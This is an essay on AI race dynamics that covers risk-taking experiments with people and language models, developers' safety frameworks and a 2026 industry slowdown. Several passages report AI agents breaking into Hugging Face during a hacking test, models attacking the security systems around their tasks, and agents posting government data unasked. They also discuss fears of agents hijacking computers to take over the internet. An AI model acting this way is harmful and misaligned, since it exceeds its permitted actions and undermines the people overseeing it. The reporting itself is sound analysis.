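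Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. For three of Google's Gemini models, it ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the seven models were small, cheap versions, although the paper's title refers to frontier models.

The models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues grouped all the races by similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two, which both began with the two players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a typical person, and about half of its races fit none of the eleven patterns.

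Some models responded to the level of risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Over the same range, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of choosing Unsafe fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told some models how cautious or daring the executive they were playing was, using six levels. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. If a company let AI agents make such choices, the wording of the agents' instructions could affect those choices more than the danger does.

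Two of the OpenAI models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model became steadily less safe as the groups grew. Pham and colleagues do not treat this as a test of group size alone, because the payment for each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

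In these larger races, when GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading, which might suggest that falling behind led it to take more risks. With a daring executive the order reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the rules. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who habitually choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead. The same effect makes the human results harder to interpret, since winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

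A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They do not report this test for the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how many of those models understood the game.

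### Choosing for someone else

In these races, as in the main model of Han and colleagues, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the races cannot show how people treat dangers to others.

Psychologists and economists have studied how people take risks for others by comparing two groups. One group chooses between a safe and a risky option for themselves. The other makes the same choice for a friend, a client, a patient or a stranger, who usually has no say in it.

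Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) combines the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves (d = 0.10, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group). If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person deciding for others would take more risk than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

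Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. However, an average near zero can hide large differences that cancel out. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes another meta-analysis, which separated choices where people could lose something from choices where they could only gain. These are the main patterns in the two analyses:

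| Type of decision | How people choose for others, compared with themselves | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | More cautiously | Batteux and colleagues |
| Personal relationships, such as asking someone out | Less cautiously | Batteux and colleagues |
| Money, described as a gain | Less cautiously | Batteux and colleagues |
| Money, described as a loss | More cautiously | Batteux and colleagues |
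| Any subject, with possible losses | More cautiously (d = 0.33) | Marginal Revolution |
| Any subject, with gains only | About the same (d = −0.06) | Marginal Revolution |

How a choice is described matters because people tend to avoid risking gains but take risks to escape losses. A manager may prefer a safe plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs, but reject the same plan when a colleague says it eliminates 400 jobs. Both tendencies seem to weaken when people make decisions about money for others. A common explanation is that someone else's loss provokes less emotion.

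Another theory is that people choose for others whatever they think others would approve of. In matters such as romance, where people admire boldness, they recommend more risk to others than they would take themselves. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, found that this reverses in matters of physical safety, where people value caution and were more protective of others than of themselves. If this theory applies to AI developers, their caution would depend on whether the people around them admire speed or restraint.

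Fear of blame may also affect how much risk people take for others. The meta-analysis that Marginal Revolution quotes proposes that people who choose for others care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about earning credit for a gain. In its data, people were more cautious for others with whom they had a reciprocal relationship (d = 0.33) than for those with whom they had none (d = 0.11). The gap could easily be due to chance, since only six results concerned reciprocal relationships. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk with someone else's money than with their own, until the experimenters held them accountable for the result. They also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservative treatments for patients than for themselves because they fear lawsuits. A large enough catastrophe could remove this kind of accountability by leaving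 nobody to hold the decision-maker responsible.

The results of smaller studies are hard to reconcile. In two experiments in *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (2018), people were more cautious for others than for themselves when the choice involved gains, but there was no difference when it involved losses. The meta-analysis in Marginal Revolution reports the opposite pattern. In Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, people were more cautious for others when they learned the odds by experience, but the difference disappeared when they also read a description of the odds.

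Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option paid more on average. This caution therefore cost the other person money, and the researchers attribute it to ill will rather than concern.

Most of these studies used students or other members of the public. People who make decisions for others at work might behave differently, so Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, reported in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025). The participants included financial advisers, local government managers and staff at a large hospital, most of them managers. They imagined a decision about pension investments, layoffs or pay, and chose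 between a safe and a risky plan either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. In every experiment, though, people took more risk when the description emphasised losses.

The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about d = 0.25 to 0.4, so they are evidence against the large effects of 0.66 to 0.78 that Polman and Wu found in some hypothetical high-stakes decisions. They could not reliably detect an average difference of 0.10.

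All this research has a more basic limitation when applied to AI races. In these studies, the person choosing usually gains nothing from the risk, and someone else receives both the possible benefit and the possible harm, like a client whose financial adviser picks a bold investment. A frontier developer, however, keeps much of the profit from its gamble but bears only a small part of the possible harm. People who are careful on a friend's behalf may be less careful when the friend's safety costs them money.

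### Using up what later groups need

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an "intergenerational goods game" in which players' own earnings conflict with the prospects of later players. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, it doesn't refill, and every later generation earns nothing from it. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

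A fair share was 10 units. Taking 20 instead earned a player about 50 cents more, and later players could not reward or punish anyone for their choice. A purely selfish player would therefore always take 20.

Most players were not purely selfish. When everyone chose freely, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools survived the first generation. Two were left by the third generation, and no fourth generation received a full pool. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. Similarly, in Polborn's model of competing developers, the least restrained developer determines the danger for everyone.

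Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote. All five players proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

Voting helped in two ways. It reduced the number of restrained people a group needed from all five (unless some took less than their share) to any three. If each player independently has a 68% chance of showing restraint, all five will do so 15% of the time, but at least three will 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people that others could not exploit their restraint, and the share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88%. At that rate, the chance of a restrained majority is about 99%.

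Voting worked much less well when it bound only some of the players. Three people followed the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of games, and only 1.5% of the pools survived 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding emissions limits for only some countries. An agreement to slow AI development that left out a few capable developers could have the same weakness, if those few could cause a catastrophe by themselves.

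Voting still worked fairly well when restraint meant giving up more. For every 10 units that the researchers cut from the safe limit, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points. It fell by only about 5 points for every 10-point drop in the probability of a future generation.

Later researchers have adapted the game. A field experiment from January 2026 compared generations of one person with generations of three people who decided at the same time. The three could ruin the resource by failing to coordinate, even when the individuals cared about the future. This fits the original result and comes closer to showing that having several decision-makers itself contributes to the damage. Hauser's *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls* (2025) reviews this research and similarly concludes that many people will make sacrifices for future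 generations, but a few who won't can undo the effort.

Voting succeeded only because most players were willing to hold back. Later generations had no vote, and a selfish majority could have voted to empty the pool. "Accepting risks for people not yet born" discusses the ethical question of whether a present majority has the standing to take such risks. The votes also took place within a single group. If five companies each held a vote among their own staff, the staff of each could still vote to race because they expected the other four companies to race.

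### From small stakes to real companies

Participants could earn at most a £5 bonus in the AI race and $1 in the intergenerational game. These small stakes may matter less than they seem to. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recruited online cooperated about as much as people in laboratories playing for roughly ten times as much. Mayiwar notes that Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and imaginary decisions. But similar behavior for $1 and $10 is weak evidence of how a company would act with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

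The participants were also individuals who had volunteered for a short online task, and Hauser and colleagues excluded nearly half of their recruits for failing questions about the rules. Companies have boards, lawyers, safety staff and investors, and their executives answer for decisions over years. This could make a company more careful than a person playing alone, or less careful if each person involved assumes that someone else is responsible for the danger.

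Players also knew from the instructions exactly how many units would empty the pool, or how much risk each Unsafe choice added. AI developers, by contrast, disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe and do not know where the limit lies. A player who might have stopped at 50 units could easily take 60 if they knew only that the limit was between 40 and 90.

No experiment can put people in real danger of catastrophe. When a pool ran out, the next players still collected their 50-cent fee and missed only a bonus. People might be far more careful if lives depended on their choices, or they might find a small probability of an enormous disaster too abstract to affect them.

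Researchers could get closer to the situation of AI developers by running the Safe and Unsafe race in four versions, with or without a rival and with setbacks that cost either the player or a group of bystanders who had earned money earlier. Comparing players with and without a rival would show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Comparing the two kinds of setback would show whether people take more risk when others pay for it. The version with both a rival and bystanders would test whether competition makes people especially careless with other people's money.

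## What developers' policies and releases show

Frontier developers face the real stakes that experiments lack, and they publish some of their reasoning. The fullest records are safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Several frameworks cover what the company will do if a rival is less careful, which is direct evidence of how far its standards depend on other companies.

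### What companies say about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability would create an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI promises not to release either kind until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

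One clause covers a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to prove it

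Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause makes some sense for misuse risks, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model, and once that model is available, safeguards on the others prevent less harm. The last condition also limits how far standards can fall, since OpenAI cannot cite a careless rival to justify becoming the most careless developer. But a single company with no such rule could lower the minimum standard for everyone else.

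OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its safety advisers weigh the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets looser terms than OpenAI's policy. Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little danger if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept its protection against theft as adequate if this matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival. Google DeepMind does not promise in this passage to announce such a decision.

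For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, Google DeepMind may still judge its protection against theft by comparing it with what others use. But it does not list rivals' other safeguards among the factors it considers when deciding whether such a model is safe enough to deploy. Leaving them out makes sense because a second model that escapes control adds to the danger from the first. In the earlier example, two firms' separate 30% risks combined to make 51%.

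Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is vaguer about competitors. Meta compares each new model with similar ones from inside and outside the company, and may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve", which could mean strengthening or weakening them. The current policy of xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which took effect on 30 June 2026. It describes the company's approach to mitigating significant risks and warns that xAI cannot easily anticipate every use of its models.

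### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for different levels of model capability. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the policy more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. It also stopped treating a model's early ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had first chosen warranted them. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large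 numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which did not depend on a few employees stealing the model.

Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

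Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes the argument at more length. Earlier versions required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version argues that the danger to society depends on all developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," referring to the industry recommendations. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. By its own account, then, Anthropic loosened its commitment because of competition it expected.

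Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
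- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

The first promise is to do what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. In the second, Anthropic is like a player in a stag hunt who will hold back if the others do. Both promises require evidence that may be impossible to get, since one secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from either. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves it free not to pause.

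People still disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. Commenters on his defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argue about what earlier writing on these policies had promised. One side says that this writing relied mainly on governments to act and discussed escape clauses. The other replies that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say that a company would delay only if its rivals did.

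### Who accepts the risk inside each company

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve it if marginal risk plays a major part |
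| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Legal, compliance and safety staff carry out reviews |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams review the remaining risk |

Of the developers, OpenAI states most explicitly that someone must accept the risks that remain after safeguards. Its chief executive's responsibilities include "accepting any residual risks". The chief executive or a designate also appoints the advisory group and can make decisions without it.

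Anthropic has the strictest procedure for decisions that depend on competitors. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it, the company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of rivals. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The trust, which can elect a majority of the board, must then approve the decision. Anthropic also plans to publish outside reviews of some risk assessments, but the reviewers can only criticise a decision, not block it.

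Google DeepMind does not name the person or committee that accepts a risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

An internal veto can make a careless decision less likely, but the public does not choose any of the people in the table, so a veto does not settle whether they may accept risks on the public's behalf.

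### Testing, safety reports and delays

Competition could also affect how long a company tests its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI's new framework, released in April 2025, followed press reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by experts, follow when OpenAI's safety advisers want more evidence. Automation could let the company do the same checks in less time, or it could leave too little time to find dangers the automated tests were not designed to detect.

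Anthropic's record shows why the amount of testing is hard to judge from a schedule. In 2024 it extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Staffing is another possible sign of a company's priorities, but the facts can be hard for outsiders to verify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

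xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the clearest case of a release without a public safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and its risk assessments, but released Grok 4 and earlier versions without such a report. Outsiders therefore could not check whether xAI had done the tests. The missing report does not show that xAI skipped them, or that competition was the reason.

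Other companies have also given themselves some flexibility on timing. Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and may try a model on a limited share of its users after only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

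The best-documented delay is OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models for two weeks. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra.

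In this situation, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether those controls met the Critical standard, and OpenAI both wrote that standard and judged whether it had met it.

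OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were strong enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and the earlier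 model refused 59%.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. The company restricted access to the most powerful hacking tools and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This episode is evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI gave up training time while it had strong rivals, and it justified the release by the strength of its safeguards rather than by its rivals' actions. But an AI break-in at another company gives a developer commercial reasons to be careful, and a delay of a few weeks may have been too short to threaten OpenAI's place in the race. Anthropic's month-long delay to strengthen its protection against theft is limited evidence for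 the same reasons. Neither case shows what a developer would do if safety required it to wait a year while others continued.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a safety practice and makes it public, which attracts researchers who care about safety and customers who want reliable products. Rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing either group. The first company no longer has an advantage, which gives it a reason to find the next improvement.

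Safety frameworks fit this account fairly well. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In its 2025 version, OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta has since promised to publish a "model spec" describing how its AI should behave, as OpenAI had already done. Developers may also imitate each other's releases. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's gradual release of Astra with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its Mythos model.

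However, companies may have adopted frameworks for other reasons. The idea came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. Governments then secured promises of openness from many developers at the Seoul summit. OpenAI's acknowledgements are direct evidence that it borrowed from rivals, but the dates alone cannot show whether other developers copied Anthropic or responded to governments and researchers.

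Copying a policy is also easier than copying the conduct it describes, as Grok 4 showed. Outside comparisons can make the difference easier to see. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an independent panel to review companies' safety practices. But even well-informed customers are likely to care most about dangers to themselves. A bank has a strong reason to avoid a model that leaks its data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder to use against somebody else.

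Developers' imitation of one another's frameworks may have mattered most by shaping the law, which can bind even companies that would never have copied a rival voluntarily. GovAI reports that the frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now sets out how the company meets such requirements.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay a model to do so. Its reason for dropping its pledge to pause also implies that it does not expect rivals to follow if it pauses. A race to the top could therefore spread better tests and reports while doing little to make developers delay their models.

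Another objection is that a careful leader still speeds up the field. To influence its rivals, it has to build models good enough to attract customers and researchers, and those models put pressure on everyone else. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative when it released Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's best models.

Whether a careful company's example outweighs the speed it adds to the race depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the company's example would cut it to 8%. If the company's presence also deprives the field of a year of safety research that would have cut the chance to 7%, it does more harm than good. Its presence is a net gain if rivals would have moved almost as fast without it. Supporting Amodei's argument therefore requires evidence of how fast rivals would have moved, as well as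 evidence that they copied the company.

### Competition, new evidence or cost

A company may weaken a safeguard because its rivals lack it, because new evidence suggests it is unnecessary, or because it costs too much. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite could reflect all three. The company blamed competition for the change to its pledge, but also said fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked, fix shortcomings and be more open about its decisions.

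Cost may explain another gap in Anthropic's policy. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing them, but its own plan promises ambitious research into such security without guaranteeing that the company will achieve it. Google DeepMind recommends a similar level, says the whole field must adopt it, and warns of "substantial innovation costs". A company might hold back because competitors would overtake it, or because it does not yet know how to provide such security at a cost it could afford even without competitors.

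The reasons companies give are useful evidence, but companies have an interest in giving reasons that make them look good. A company may find it less embarrassing to blame rivals than to admit that a promise was expensive, and least embarrassing to cite new research.

The pattern of changes over time would be better evidence. If competition causes the changes, a company should tend to relax a safeguard when a rival catches up and restore it when the rival falls behind or adopts the same safeguard. If new evidence causes them, the research should come before the decision and should persuade independent experts without reference to what rivals are doing. If cost causes them, even a company with a long lead should drop its most expensive safeguards first.

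Anthropic has promised to use a lead over its rivals for safety. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else was close, but still did not slow down to contain the risk, competition would be a poor explanation for that choice. Anthropic also requires a competitor analysis for some decisions, which could show how much rivals mattered if Anthropic does not redact the important parts.

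The public record shows how long OpenAI held back Astra, but not how long it would have waited if no rival had had a comparable model. Internal estimates of what OpenAI would lose with each extra week of delay, and earlier drafts of the safety assessment, would help answer that question. They would be most convincing if staff had written them before anyone knew the release date.

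## The attempt to slow AI development in late 2026

OpenAI delayed Astra because of a danger it had found in its own model. In September 2026 the leaders of several competing developers said that the whole field was moving too fast. Their actions since then partly test whether competitors who believe this can slow down.

### From the July break-in to the September essay

The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

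On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

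Political pressure grew over the following weeks. An Anthropic researcher resigned, some members of Congress demanded action, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a forced pause.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal so single-mindedly that he feared what a more capable group would do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

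Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed by early afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz cautioned that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant.

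### Three steps, one taken alone

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
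3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is by definition harder to take alone, and Amodei expected some kinds of coordination to need government support because of legal obstacles. The slowdown has already led to an antitrust suit, discussed in "What the law lets developers decide".

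Embedded evaluators are meant to solve a trust problem. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If the race is a stag hunt, evaluators inside each company could also reassure rivals enough for them to hold back.

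An early assessment shows how competition can limit what rivals are able to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. A sceptical rival still has to trust METR's judgement because it cannot examine that evidence.

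Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. However, a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, and METR has no such power.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes what the evaluators could monitor, including how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If several developers regularly published such figures, a slowdown should be visible in them.

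### A second pause at OpenAI and the White House Accord

Thirteen days after the essay, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second such pause in three months. Hours earlier, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

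On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and commits the signers to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with audits by company staff and outsiders, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

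Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the reported commitments cover how companies check their own work, not how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The November follow-up

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law to make developers slow down. He still considered a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details of his five principles:

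- **Risk assessment:** Developers would assess the dangers whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to give them access.
- **A speed limit:** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
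- **Pacing:** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Waiting would give people time to study each new model before it influenced the next.

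Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had decided that the model required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would postpone training further if necessary.

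### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

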